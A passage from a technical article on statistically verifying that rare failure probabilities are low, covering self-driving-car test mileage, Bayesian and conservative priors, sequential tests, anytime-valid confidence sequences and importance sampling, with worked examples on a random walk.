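| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row is the zero-failure bound with miles in place of runs. The middle row requires about 96 failures, because a 95% interval of ±20% corresponds to a relative standard error of about 10%. The bottom row is the mileage at which a car that is truly 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

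These figures are based on the assumptions that every mile carries the same independent risk, that the car does not change during the test, and that the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock note that the human rate is uncertain and changing, and that it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Accounting for this uncertainty would increase the miles required. They conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Crash rates are much easier to measure, but using them to draw conclusions about death rates requires assuming how the two are related.

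### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics lets an engineer use what they know about p before the first run. The engineer expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the observed runs to give a posterior distribution, which supports statements such as "p is below one in a million with probability 95%". Unlike a confidence level, a posterior probability is a degree of belief about this particular p, and its reliability depends on the prior.

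*A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems* (Jha, Clarke and colleagues, 2009) brought sequential Bayesian testing into statistical model checking. After each run, the algorithm computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed results if the claim about p is true divided by their probability if it is false, with both probabilities averaged over the prior. The algorithm accepts the claim when the factor exceeds a threshold T and rejects it when the factor falls below 1/T. The prior is usually a Beta distribution, which makes the calculation easy. After k failures in n runs, a Beta prior with parameters a and b becomes a Beta posterior with parameters a + k and b + n − k.

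This test, unlike that of Younes and Simmons, needs no indifference region. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, proved that the test's probability of error is at most 1/T for any prior. However, this bound applies to the error averaged over the prior distribution of p. The test behaves almost identically whether p is just above the threshold or just below it, so in at least one of these cases it is wrong about half the time or more.

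Zuliani and colleagues also introduced a Bayesian method for estimating p, which stops when an interval of the chosen width has enough posterior probability. For a property that holds with probability 0.9999, a half-width of 0.001 and a required posterior probability of 99.999%, the method used 6,662 runs on average, compared with 5.8 million for the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. Most of this saving doesn't depend on the prior. The zero-failure bound, which uses no prior, gives an upper limit of 0.002, the full width of the interval, at the same confidence after about 5,800 runs without a failure.

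They consider the choice of prior a minor issue in statistical model checking, because runs take little computation and the evidence eventually outweighs a reasonable prior. This was largely true in their experiments on a fuel controller, which used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. The hardest case took 1,626 runs with a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, and 1,463 with a prior concentrated near the true value.

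The argument is much weaker when no run fails. A million clean runs are almost equally probable whether p is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹, so they barely change the relative belief in these two values. An engineer who begins with equal belief in 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ still gives 10⁻⁷ a probability of 47.5% after those runs. For values of p below about 1/n, the posterior largely keeps the shape of the prior.

Standard "neutral" priors do not avoid this problem. With a uniform prior, reaching a 95% posterior probability that p is at most one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, one fewer than the zero-failure bound requires. With the Jeffreys prior, it takes about 1.9 million. Before any runs, the uniform prior gives only a one-in-a-million probability that p is that small, far lower than an engineer who has spent years making the system safe would give.

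### Using only the beliefs an engineer can defend

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an engineer state a few beliefs instead of a full prior, then finds the prior that agrees with them and gives the worst result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They assumed a belief of strength θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the engineers' design goal, and a very small lower limit on any car's failure rate. They then examined how strongly a test with no failures supports the weaker claim that the rate is at most p.

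With no failures, the worst prior is easy to find. It places the whole of θ at exactly ε, the acceptable value that clean runs support least. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, the unacceptable value that clean runs count against least. After n clean miles, the posterior probability of the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives approximately

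n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues took p to be human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε to be a hundredth of that. With a prior belief of 90% that the car meets the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. With a prior belief of 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million.

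The lower figure of 69 million miles depends on the engineer already being 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The test only raises confidence in a much weaker claim from 90% to 95%. If the prior belief were 95%, the formula would require no miles. The argument therefore depends on how well the engineer can justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on verification of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, and on how often similarly verified systems later proved faulty.

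However many miles the car drives without a failure, the stated belief never justifies a bound below ε, because the worst prior puts no probability there. Failures also increase the number of miles required. To show a rate 20% below the human one, the classical calculation needs 5 billion miles, while the conservative method with θ = 0.9 needs 79 billion if 43 deaths occur over that distance.

Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier testing. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a failure, and the engineer is 99% sure that its successor is no worse. The successor still needs about 19 million failure-free miles. If the engineer is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original version needed, because the engineer now relies on the belief that the successor is no worse, which is weaker than the earlier belief that the original met its design goal.

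Assumptions chosen by intuition to be pessimistic can turn out to be optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that is worst for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, can give overoptimistic results for another, such as the probability of meeting a limit. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with incomplete records. A log may show that a car's safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it missed a hazard or braked unnecessarily. Even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

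### Sampling only what analysis leaves open

When the system is a program whose text is available, the extra information can come from proof instead of belief. Suppose an analysis proves that every run outside some region R is safe, and that a run falls in R with probability w. Then p = w · p_R, where p_R is the probability of failure within the region. To show that p is at most τ, the analyst only has to show that p_R is at most τ/w, which takes

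n = w · ln(1/δ)/τ

clean runs drawn from R. The saving is a factor of 1/w. For a target of one in a billion at 95% confidence, the 3 billion runs fall to 3 million if w is one in a thousand, and to 3,000 if w is one in a million. If w is no larger than τ, the proof alone is enough.

In the walk, the first step goes down with probability 2/3, and the run then ends safely at 0. The analyst can therefore start each run from position 2 and needs only a third as many runs. The total number of steps falls by only a third, however, because the excluded runs were the shortest ones, and runs from position 2 take about six steps instead of three.

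An earlier paper, *Expressing and Verifying Probabilistic Assertions* (Sampson et al., 2014), also combines program analysis with sampling. A programmer states in the code that a condition must hold with at least a given probability. The paper's tool, MayHap, translates the program into a Bayesian network, a graph of random quantities and their dependencies, and simplifies it using known statistical rules. It then computes the probability directly if it can and otherwise samples the simplified network.

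Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, divide the inputs into regions according to the branches in the program. Their tool, DiSE, uses a solver that can prove logical statements about integers. If the solver proves that all inputs in a region give the same verdict, the region needs no samples. In the other regions, DiSE either takes samples or splits the region further and tries another proof, depending on which it expects to reduce the error more for the computation required.

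One of their examples is a safety monitor that always behaves correctly on inputs below 50. Those inputs have a total probability of 99.43%, and the solver settles all of them in one call. Whether the monitor fails on larger inputs depends on a condition the solver can't handle. Ordinary sampling would reach these larger inputs about once in 176 draws, whereas DiSE draws only from them. Ray and Thakkar prove that the true probability lies within the reported error with probability at least 1 − δ. That error is the uncertainty in the sampled regions, weighted by their probabilities, plus the full probability of any region that the tool has neither sampled nor settled.

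In a test with a failure-like event of probability 0.0067, DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether the probability was above or below a threshold. Plain sampling had not decided after 200,000 runs when the threshold was within 0.0005 of the true value. But for events with a probability above about 0.01, plain sampling was more efficient.

The results on 126 programs from a software verification competition were more mixed. DiSE computed the probability exactly for 59 of them, compared with 51 for a method that relied on proof alone. It gave a narrower interval than plain sampling on 64 programs and a wider one on 62, and its median half-width was 0.003, compared with 0.0005 for plain sampling. The plain sampler used Wilson intervals, which can contain the true probability less often than their stated confidence level when that probability is near 0 or 1, so part of the sampler's advantage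 may come from a weaker guarantee.

The tool handles integer inputs that vary independently. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs and kept 126 after removing those that the tool could not process or that ran too long. The billion-to-one example was calculated rather than tested in an experiment, and it requires the exact distribution of inputs. If real use produces inputs from R ten times as often as the analyst assumed, the failure probability can be ten times the certified limit, even if the proof and the sampling were correct.

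## Sequential tests and intervals valid at every stopping time

Suppose an analyst plans to show that the failure probability p is at most one in a million by completing 3 million runs without a failure, but run 2,100,000 fails. The zero-failure bound no longer applies, and adding runs until the result looks better raises the chance of a false conclusion above the stated 5%. Sequential methods let the analyst decide when to stop based on the results so far, while keeping that chance within the stated limit.

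### The sequential probability ratio test

Younes and Simmons based their procedure on this test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The analyst chooses two probabilities, p₀ and a larger p₁. The test decides between "safe" (p ≤ p₀) and "unsafe" (p ≥ p₁), and the gap between the two values is the indifference region. After n runs with k failures, it computes how much more probable the results are under p₁ than under p₀:

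Λ = [p₁ᵏ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / [p₀ᵏ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

Each failure multiplies Λ by p₁/p₀, and each run without a failure multiplies it by a number slightly below 1. Sampling continues until Λ either rises to (1 − β)/α, and the test classifies the system as unsafe, or falls to β/(1 − α), and the test classifies it as safe. As before, α limits the probability of classifying a safe system as unsafe, and β limits the probability of the opposite error.

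The boundaries limit the errors because every sequence of runs that ends at an upper boundary A is at least A times as probable under p₁ as under p₀. The total probability of these sequences is therefore also at least A times as large under p₁ as under p₀. The total under p₁ cannot exceed 1, so a system with p = p₀ reaches the upper boundary with probability at most 1/A. The same argument works for the lower boundary. With α = β = 5%, Wald's boundaries are 19 and 1/19, which limit each error to about 5.3%. Boundaries of 20 and 1/20 keep both errors at 5% or less but require slightly more runs.

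Suppose p₀ is one in a million and p₁ is two in a million. The logarithm of Λ starts at 0, and the test stops when it reaches 2.944 or −2.944. Each failure adds ln 2, or 0.693, to it, and each clean run subtracts about one millionth. If no run fails, the test accepts after 2.9 million runs. Each failure delays acceptance by 693,000 runs. Rejection takes at least five failures, and five are enough only if they all occur within the first 521,000 runs.

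The average length of the test is the logarithm's average final value divided by its average change per run, which is 0.693p − 10⁻⁶. For p = 10⁻⁶, the average change is −3.07 × 10⁻⁷. The logarithm ends near −2.944 about 95% of the time and near 2.944 about 5% of the time, so its average final value is −2.65 and the average length is about 8.6 million runs. For p = 2 × 10⁻⁶, the average length is about 6.9 million runs. These figures ignore the small amount by which the logarithm exceeds the upper boundary after the last failure.

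A test with a fixed number of runs and the same two error limits needs 15.7 million runs and accepts if at most 22 of them fail. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues measured a similar saving in runs for larger probabilities in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (2014). They repeated each test 1,000 times with 5% errors and p at the edge of the indifference region. In three cases where the fixed test needed 64, 4,500 and 676,000 runs, the sequential test needed on average 37, 2,140 and 312,000, respectively.

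The saving is much larger when p is far from the threshold. In one experiment, the threshold was 0.5, the true probability was 0.6, and the indifference region extended 0.001 on either side of the threshold. The fixed test took 676,000 runs because its sample size has to be large enough for a probability of 0.501. The sequential test finished after about 3,700 runs.

The sequential test has no fixed maximum length. Younes and Simmons mention Wald's remedy of stopping the test at a limit high enough to leave the error probabilities practically unchanged.

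### Inside the indifference region

If p lies between p₀ and p₁, the error limits don't apply. In the example, the logarithm's average change per run is zero when p is about 1.44 × 10⁻⁶. It then moves up and down at random until it reaches a boundary, which takes about 12.5 million runs on average, and the two verdicts are about equally likely. In a similar case studied by Reijsbergen and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.5, a true probability of 0.501 and a region extending 0.1 to either side of the threshold, the test stopped after 68 runs on average and was right 48% of the time.

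Such a verdict looks the same in the output as a reliable one. Reijsbergen (2013), in *Efficient Simulation Techniques for Stochastic Model Checking*, considers this the main argument against the test when the analyst has no natural choice for the region. If the region is too wide, the test can be no more reliable than a coin toss, but narrowing the region by a factor of ten makes the test about ten times longer for the same p.

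For a safety standard, the position of the region matters as much as its width. The walk's failure probability is 9.54 × 10⁻⁷, so with p₀ = 10⁻⁶ and p₁ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ it passes about 96% of the time, after an average of 8.1 million runs. Passing only rules out probabilities of two in a million or more. The zero-failure bound can rule out the same values after 1.5 million runs without a failure, but the walk has only a 24% chance of completing that many without one.

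If the standard is a strict one in a million, p₁ must equal the standard and p₀ must be lower. If p₀ is half the standard, the test needs 5.9 million runs even if none fails, and it rejects the walk about 92% of the time, although the walk meets the standard. To pass the walk 95% of the time, the analyst would have to raise p₀ to the walk's failure probability, and the test would then take about 2.4 billion runs on average.

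Younes and Simmons also extended the test to monitors that sometimes give the wrong verdict, which can happen when judging a run requires further simulation. If the monitor misses a failure with probability at most α′ and reports a false one with probability at most β′, the probability of a reported failure lies between p(1 − α′) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − β′). The extended test computes Λ with the least favourable values in this range. For rare failures the upper end is roughly p + β′, so a monitor with a false-alarm probability of up to one in 100,000 can't help distinguish a failure probability of one in a million from two in a million.

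### Stopping when an ordinary interval looks good

The analyst whose run failed could instead recompute the ordinary 95% upper limit on p as more runs come in, and stop when it falls to one in a million. This happens at 3.0 million runs if none has failed, at 4.7 million if one has, at 6.3 million if two have, and so on. Each limit is valid if the number of runs is fixed in advance, but here a system with p just above one in a million gets a new chance to pass at each of these points. Its probability of passing is 5% at the first point, 7.6% by the second, and nearly 13% by the sixth, which comes at 10.5 million runs.

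If an analyst keeps adding runs until the system passes, it eventually will. Reijsbergen and colleagues explain that the difference between the observed and expected number of failures typically grows in proportion to √n, as does the margin that an ordinary interval allows, so random variation exceeds that margin sooner or later. Even adding just one more batch of runs after an inconclusive first batch can nearly double the chance of error.

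Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that checking for significance repeatedly as data arrive, and stopping once a result is significant, raises the rate of false positives. Anscombe named this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

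Several statistical model checkers use the Chow–Robbins scheme by default. It repeatedly computes a normal confidence interval as samples arrive and stops once the half-width is at most ε, regardless of which values the interval contains. Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that the coverage approaches the stated confidence level as ε goes to zero, but it can be lower than that level for any particular ε.

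The scheme fails because the interval's width depends on the estimate. When failures are rare, a sample with too few of them gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow, so the scheme stops before more runs can correct the error. A sample with too many failures gives a wider interval, so the scheme continues and the error can shrink. Suppose p = 2%, ε = 0.01 and the minimum is 100 runs. With probability 13%, none of the first 100 runs fails. The normal interval then has zero width, and the scheme stops with an estimate of 0, which is wrong by twice the permitted error. The chance of exceeding the permitted error is therefore at least 13%, rather than the nominal 5%.

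Budde and colleagues also reject the Clopper–Pearson version because the width of its interval depends on the estimate too, but the shortfall in coverage can be small. Jegourel, Sun and Dong tested this version at 95% confidence with ε = 0.01 in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (2017), and its lowest coverage was 94%. They used only 200 repetitions, too few to tell 94% from 95%. In every set of experiments, at least one estimate was off by more than 1.25ε.

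### Two-stage schemes

A sound alternative is to use a first batch of runs only to decide how many more are needed. The analyst splits the permitted error probability δ into two parts. The first, δ′, covers the chance that a rough interval from the first batch misses p. The rest covers the chance of error in the final estimate, and the analyst sets the number of further runs by assuming that p has the least favourable value in the rough interval.

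Jegourel and colleagues combine this idea with a bound that Massart proved in 1990. Where the Okamoto bound assumes a variance of 1/4, Massart's uses a value close to the actual variance, p(1 − p). If x is the upper end of the rough interval and lies below 1/2, the number of runs required is

n = 2(x + ε/3)(1 − x − ε/3) · ln(2/(δ − δ′))/ε².

For example, let ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with 0.01 of δ reserved for the rough interval. If 20 of the first 1,000 runs fail, the analyst has 99% confidence that p is below about 3.3%. The formula then requires about 2,700 fresh runs, for a total of about 3,700, compared with 9,701 for a Clopper–Pearson interval planned in advance. For a model of a workstation cluster with a failure probability of about 0.0005 and ε = 0.0001, Jegourel and colleagues needed 462,077 runs, while the Okamoto bound would have required 184 million.

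The published algorithm updates the rough interval after every run, but the theorem behind it assumes that the number of runs is fixed. The guarantee is clearest in the two-stage form with fresh runs in the second stage, because the results of those runs cannot affect how many there are.

Frey's method still checks after every run, but uses a stricter confidence level for each check, chosen so that the overall coverage is right. The stricter level is hard to compute, and Jegourel and colleagues could not obtain it for any ε below 0.1 because the intermediate numbers exceeded 10³⁰⁹.

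### Confidence sequences from betting

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain p simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds even if an analyst checks the interval after every run and stops for any reason, planned or not. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct such sequences from an imaginary betting game.

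Suppose somebody proposes that the failure probability is m. A gambler who doubts this starts with one unit of money and bets on each run at odds that would be fair if m were correct. The gambler stakes a fraction q of the money on failure and the rest on success. A failure multiplies the money by q/m, and a clean run multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − m). If m is correct, the average factor is

m · q/m + (1 − m) · (1 − q)/(1 − m) = 1,

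so the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit, however many runs there are. With the same q throughout, the wealth after n runs is Wald's Λ, with q in place of p₁ and m in place of p₀. Ramdas and colleagues point out that if the true probability is q, this is the best possible bet, in the sense that it maximises the expected logarithm of the wealth.

If m is correct, the game is fair. Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts a fair game with wealth 1 and can't go into debt has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For the proof, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. Stopping doesn't change the expected wealth, which is still 1 after any number n of runs. If the gambler has reached 1/δ within n runs with probability r, the expected wealth is at least r/δ, so r is at most δ. This holds for every n, and therefore for the unlimited game.

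To obtain an interval, the analyst plays one such game against every possible m, using the same runs, and keeps only the values of m for which the gambler's wealth has never reached 1/δ. In the game against the true p, the wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the analyst never discards p, and every interval in the series contains it.

The bets determine how narrow the intervals are. For an upper limit on a rare failure, the gambler should bet that failures are rarer than m, so as to profit when m is too high. The boldest gambler stakes everything on each run being clean. At δ = 0.05, this gambler's wealth reaches 20 after n clean runs when m is about 3.0/n, which gives the zero-failure bound. An analyst can therefore check that bound after every run until the first failure without reducing the confidence level. But the first failure bankrupts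 the gambler, so later runs can't lower the limit.

A more careful gambler divides the money evenly among all the bets q = cm, with c from 0 to 1, and leaves each share in its own game. This is an example of the method of mixtures. After n runs with k failures, the total wealth is

W(m) = ∫₀¹ cᵏ · [(1 − cm)/(1 − m)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ dc.

The upper limit is the value of m at which W(m) equals 20. The table compares it with the ordinary one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which is valid only if the analyst fixes n in advance. The approximation holds for rare failures, and both columns give the limit multiplied by n.

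| Failures seen | Limit × n, n fixed in advance | Limit × n, valid at every n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 118 | 134 |

If no run fails, showing that p is at most one in a million takes 4.5 million runs with the limit valid at every n, compared with 3.0 million with the ordinary limit. But one or two failures only postpone the result, to 6.9 or 8.9 million runs, and a system that doesn't meet the standard passes with probability at most 5%, however long the analyst continues. For the walk, 100 failures would take about 105 million runs. The limit valid at every n would then be 1.28 × 10⁻⁶ and the ordinary limit 1.13 × 10⁻⁶, which puts the first almost twice as far from the estimate as the second.

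A confidence sequence stays wider than an ordinary interval however much data is collected. The width of an ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2020) constructs sequences whose width shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n). The extra factor, √(log log n), grows by only about 7% between a million and a billion runs. The constants matter more. When used to estimate a mean to a given relative error, the paper's sequence needed about half as many samples as earlier ones.

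Betting also works when each run gives a number X between 0 and 1, such as a harm divided by its known maximum. To test a proposed mean m, the gambler chooses a stake λ before each run, and the run multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(X − m). This factor again averages 1 if m is correct, and λ must be small enough that the wealth can't become negative. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let λ depend on earlier outcomes, so the bets adapt to the variance. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding's, even for a fixed number of runs. The runs don't have to be independent, as long as each has the same mean given the earlier outcomes.

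### Which method suits which question

The sequential probability ratio test usually needs the fewest runs to compare a probability with a single threshold, provided the analyst can say in advance which probabilities are so close to the threshold that either answer would be acceptable. On the walk, with p₀ = 10⁻⁶ and p₁ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, it takes 8.1 million runs on average, whereas the betting limit typically falls below two in a million after about 12 million. But the test gives only a decision, without an interval for the probability. An ordinary interval computed from the same runs would have the same flaw as the Chow–Robbins scheme, because the number of runs depends on their results.

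If the analyst can't name an indifference region, Reijsbergen and colleagues recommend considering tests that don't need one. They examined a test based on 1968 work by Darling and Robbins, an early relative of the betting methods. It draws runs until it can decide whether p is above or below the threshold, and the same error limit holds for every p except the threshold itself. With a threshold of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.501, it was right in all 1,000 repetitions but took 22 to 27 million runs. The sequential probability ratio test took 312,000 runs when its indifference region was exactly the right size, but it was right only slightly more than half the time when the region was ten times too wide. At a true probability of 0.6, the Darling–Robbins test took 1,200 to 2,000 runs, compared with 37 for a well-chosen ratio test.

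A two-stage scheme is a good choice for an interval of a given width when p is probably far from 1/2. Near 1/2, the first stage doesn't reduce the number of runs, and a fixed number of runs with a Clopper–Pearson interval is simpler and takes less computation.

Confidence sequences are best for simulations with no planned end, such as a test that runs every night on spare computers, or for simulations that any of several people watching the results may stop. The analyst can also report the current interval if the computing budget is cut. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses them for models that include choices. Each sequence applies to one fixed p, so the analyst has to start a new sequence if engineers change the model.

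None of these methods makes failures more frequent in simulation, so a stricter standard requires more runs. If the standard tightens from one in a million to one in a billion, and the indifference region shrinks in proportion, the ratio test needs 8.6 billion runs instead of 8.6 million.

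## Importance sampling: making failures frequent and correcting for it

In importance sampling, the analyst simulates an altered model in which failure is common and gives each failing run a weight that corrects for the alteration. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012) traces the idea to the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, where scientists had little computing power. In the walk example, importance sampling cuts the number of runs needed for a 10% relative standard error from about 105 million to 100.

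### The likelihood-ratio estimator

Let f(ω) be the probability of a run ω in the original model and g(ω) its probability in the altered one. Let z(ω) be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the total probability of all failing runs:

p = Σ z(ω) · f(ω).

Multiplying and dividing each term by g(ω) gives

p = Σ z(ω) · [f(ω)/g(ω)] · g(ω).

This is the mean of z(ω) · f(ω)/g(ω) when the runs come from the altered model. The fraction L(ω) = f(ω)/g(ω) is the likelihood ratio, and it serves as the weight. The analyst draws n runs from the altered model and computes

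p̂ = (1/n) · Σ L(ωᵢ) · z(ωᵢ).

Each term has mean p, so p̂ is an unbiased estimator of p for any number of runs. The simulator can compute L during the run by multiplying it at each step by the step's original probability divided by its altered probability.

The proof divides by g(ω), so the altered model must be able to produce every failing run that the original can. It may leave out safe runs, which add nothing to the sum. Suppose the altered walk always steps up. Every run then consists of the same nineteen steps and has weight (1/3)¹⁹, so the estimate is always 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is about 1,100 times too low because the altered walk can't produce any failing run that includes a step down.

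Unbiasedness says nothing about how much the estimate varies. The variance of a single term is

Σ z(ω) · f(ω)²/g(ω) − p² = p · L̄ − p²,

where L̄ is the average weight of the failing runs that the original model would produce. In plain simulation every weight is 1. Importance sampling therefore helps if L̄ is far below 1 and does harm if L̄ is above 1, which happens when the alteration makes some failing runs much rarer than they were.

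### The zero-variance distribution

The best altered model produces only failing runs, in the same proportions as the original model does:

g*(ω) = z(ω) · f(ω)/p.

Every run then has weight p, so the variance is zero and a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula for g* contains p, so an analyst who knew enough to write it down would not need to simulate.

The same obstacle appears when the analyst builds the ideal model step by step. Let h(i) be the probability that a Markov chain in state i eventually fails. The ideal model multiplies the probability of each step from i to j by h(j)/h(i). The weight of a run is then the product of the factors h(i)/h(j), which simplifies to the first value of h divided by the last. For the walk, this is h(1)/h(20) = p. Kim and Cai (2026) point out in *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network–Driven Importance Sampling*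 that finding h exactly is at least as hard as the original problem.

For the walk, h is known. The ideal walk always steps up from position 1. It steps up with probability 7/9 from position 2 and 5/7 from position 3, and this probability approaches 2/3 at higher positions. When h has no known formula, an approximation may be good enough. Kim and Cai train a neural network to approximate the logarithm of h and test it on simulated physical systems with 2 and 14 dimensions. They warn that even a small error in h can increase the variance drastically.

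### Exponential tilting and the walk

A simpler alteration applies the same change everywhere. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of a step of size x by e^(θx), which favours upward steps if θ is positive. It then divides by M(θ), the mean of e^(θx), so that the probabilities again add up to 1. For the walk,

M(θ) = 1/3 · e^θ + 2/3 · e^(−θ).

A run of T steps that ends s above its starting point has weight M(θ)ᵀ · e^(−θs). Every failing run ends 19 above its start, but failing runs differ in length, so their weights generally differ too. The weights are all equal if M(θ) = 1. Apart from θ = 0, which leaves the walk unchanged, the only solution is e^θ = 2. The tilted walk then steps up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, the reverse of the original.

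We can check the result directly. Each step up contributes a factor of (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 to the weight, and each step down contributes a factor of 2. A failing run has 19 more steps up than down, so its weight is 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The swapped walk fails with probability 2¹⁹/(2²⁰ − 1), almost exactly one half. Multiplying this probability by the weight gives 1/(2²⁰ − 1), the known value of p.

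The analyst thus only has to estimate a probability near one half, and 100 runs give a relative standard error of 10%. These runs average 27 steps instead of 3, but the total work still falls from about 315 million steps to 2,700. Because every failing run has the same weight, the analyst can also get a sound interval for p by computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for the swapped walk's failure probability and multiplying both ends by 2⁻¹⁹. With fewer than 5,000 runs, the analyst has a 95% chance of showing at 95% confidence that p is below one in a million. The sequential probability ratio test needed about 2.4 billion runs to have the same chance of passing the walk.

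Making failures even more frequent would make the estimate unreliable. If the walk steps up with probability 0.9, about 89% of runs fail, but their weights now differ. Each step down, together with the extra step up needed to offset it, multiplies the weight by 2.47. Runs with more than ten steps down account for 69% of p, yet only about one altered run in 1,600 has that many. More than half of all 1,000-run samples contain no such run, and the estimates from those samples average less than a third of p.

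The variance is infinite for this choice, and for any upward probability above about 0.74. Adding one step up and one step down to a run multiplies its term f²/g in the variance by 0.55. But the number of possible runs grows by a factor of almost four with each added pair, so the terms add up to infinity. Reijsbergen mentions infinite variance as the worst consequence of an unsuitable alteration.

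### The cross-entropy method

Few models have a formula for the right tilt. The cross-entropy method finds a good alteration by trial runs. The analyst chooses a family of altered models with adjustable parameters, then looks for the member closest to the ideal distribution g*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(g*‖g) = the average of ln(g*(ω)/g(ω)) over runs drawn from g*.

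It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as g gives less probability to runs that g* favours. Minimising it amounts to fitting the parameters to failing runs by maximum likelihood. At first there are no failing runs to fit, so the method begins with runs that merely come close:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current altered model, starting with the original one.
2. Score each run by how near it came to failure and keep the best tenth, for example. The lowest score among them is the bar.
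3. Refit the parameters to the runs kept, counting each in proportion to its likelihood ratio.
4. Repeat with the new parameters. The bar rises until it reaches failure itself.
5. Once the parameters settle, draw a final batch and compute the estimate p̂.

The third step needs the likelihood ratios because the runs come from an altered model. Without them, the fit would drift towards whatever kind of failure the current parameters produce.

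For the walk, the upward probability is the only parameter, and the score is the highest position reached. In the first batch about one run in seven reaches position 3 and one in fifteen reaches 4, so the bar is 3. The refit divides the number of upward steps by the number of all steps, counting only those taken until the walk reaches the bar, and gives about 8/9. In the second batch most runs fail, so the bar is already at 20, but 8/9 is too high. Under the original model, a failing run has on average 35 steps up and 16 down, so the best fit is 35/51, or 0.69. The next few refits approach this value from above, because small batches miss the failing runs with many steps down.

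Jégourel and colleagues adapted the method to models written as commands, each with a condition, a rate and an update to the state. In each state, the model executes one of the commands whose conditions hold, with probability proportional to its rate. The altered model multiplies each command's rate by a separate parameter, so the number of parameters depends on the length of the model's description, not on its number of states. After each batch, the algorithm scales each parameter by the ratio of how often its command occurred in the failing runs to how often it would be expected to occur at the current rates. Jégourel and colleagues proved that the best set of parameters is unique up to a common factor, but not that the algorithm always finds it.

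Their first model has about 10¹⁵ states but only three commands. A thousand molecules each of A and B combine into C, which decays into D, which decays into E. They wanted the probability that at least 470 molecules of D exist at once, far above the usual peak. They tried random parameters, with 1,000 runs per try, until a run reached the target, rather than starting with a lower target and raising it. This never took more than ten tries. Another 20 rounds of 1,000 runs each then reduced the variance by a factor of about 10⁷, as estimated from the sampled weights.

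The second model has 40,320 states, few enough for PRISM to solve it exactly. Its components break down and are repaired. They are divided into six groups, and the system fails if every component in one group is broken. With 10,000 runs per round, the average estimate was 1.7% below the exact value, and the variance fell by a factor of more than 10⁵. If a command doesn't occur in any failing run of a batch, a simple refit would set its rate to zero and exclude it permanently. Jégourel and colleagues halved its parameter instead. Even so, repairs in four of the six groups practically disappeared, so failing runs that include such a repair had almost no chance of being sampled.

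The variance computed from the sampled weights may be a very poor estimate of the true variance. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses this problem with an estimator that has guarantees at finite sample sizes.

### How the cost grows as failures become rarer

To judge a method in general, researchers consider a series of models in which p approaches zero. Let R be the mean of (L · z)² under the altered model, divided by p². The number of runs for a given relative error is proportional to R − 1. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give the two standard criteria:

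- A method has bounded relative error if R stays below some fixed number as p approaches zero. The same number of runs is then enough however rare failure becomes.
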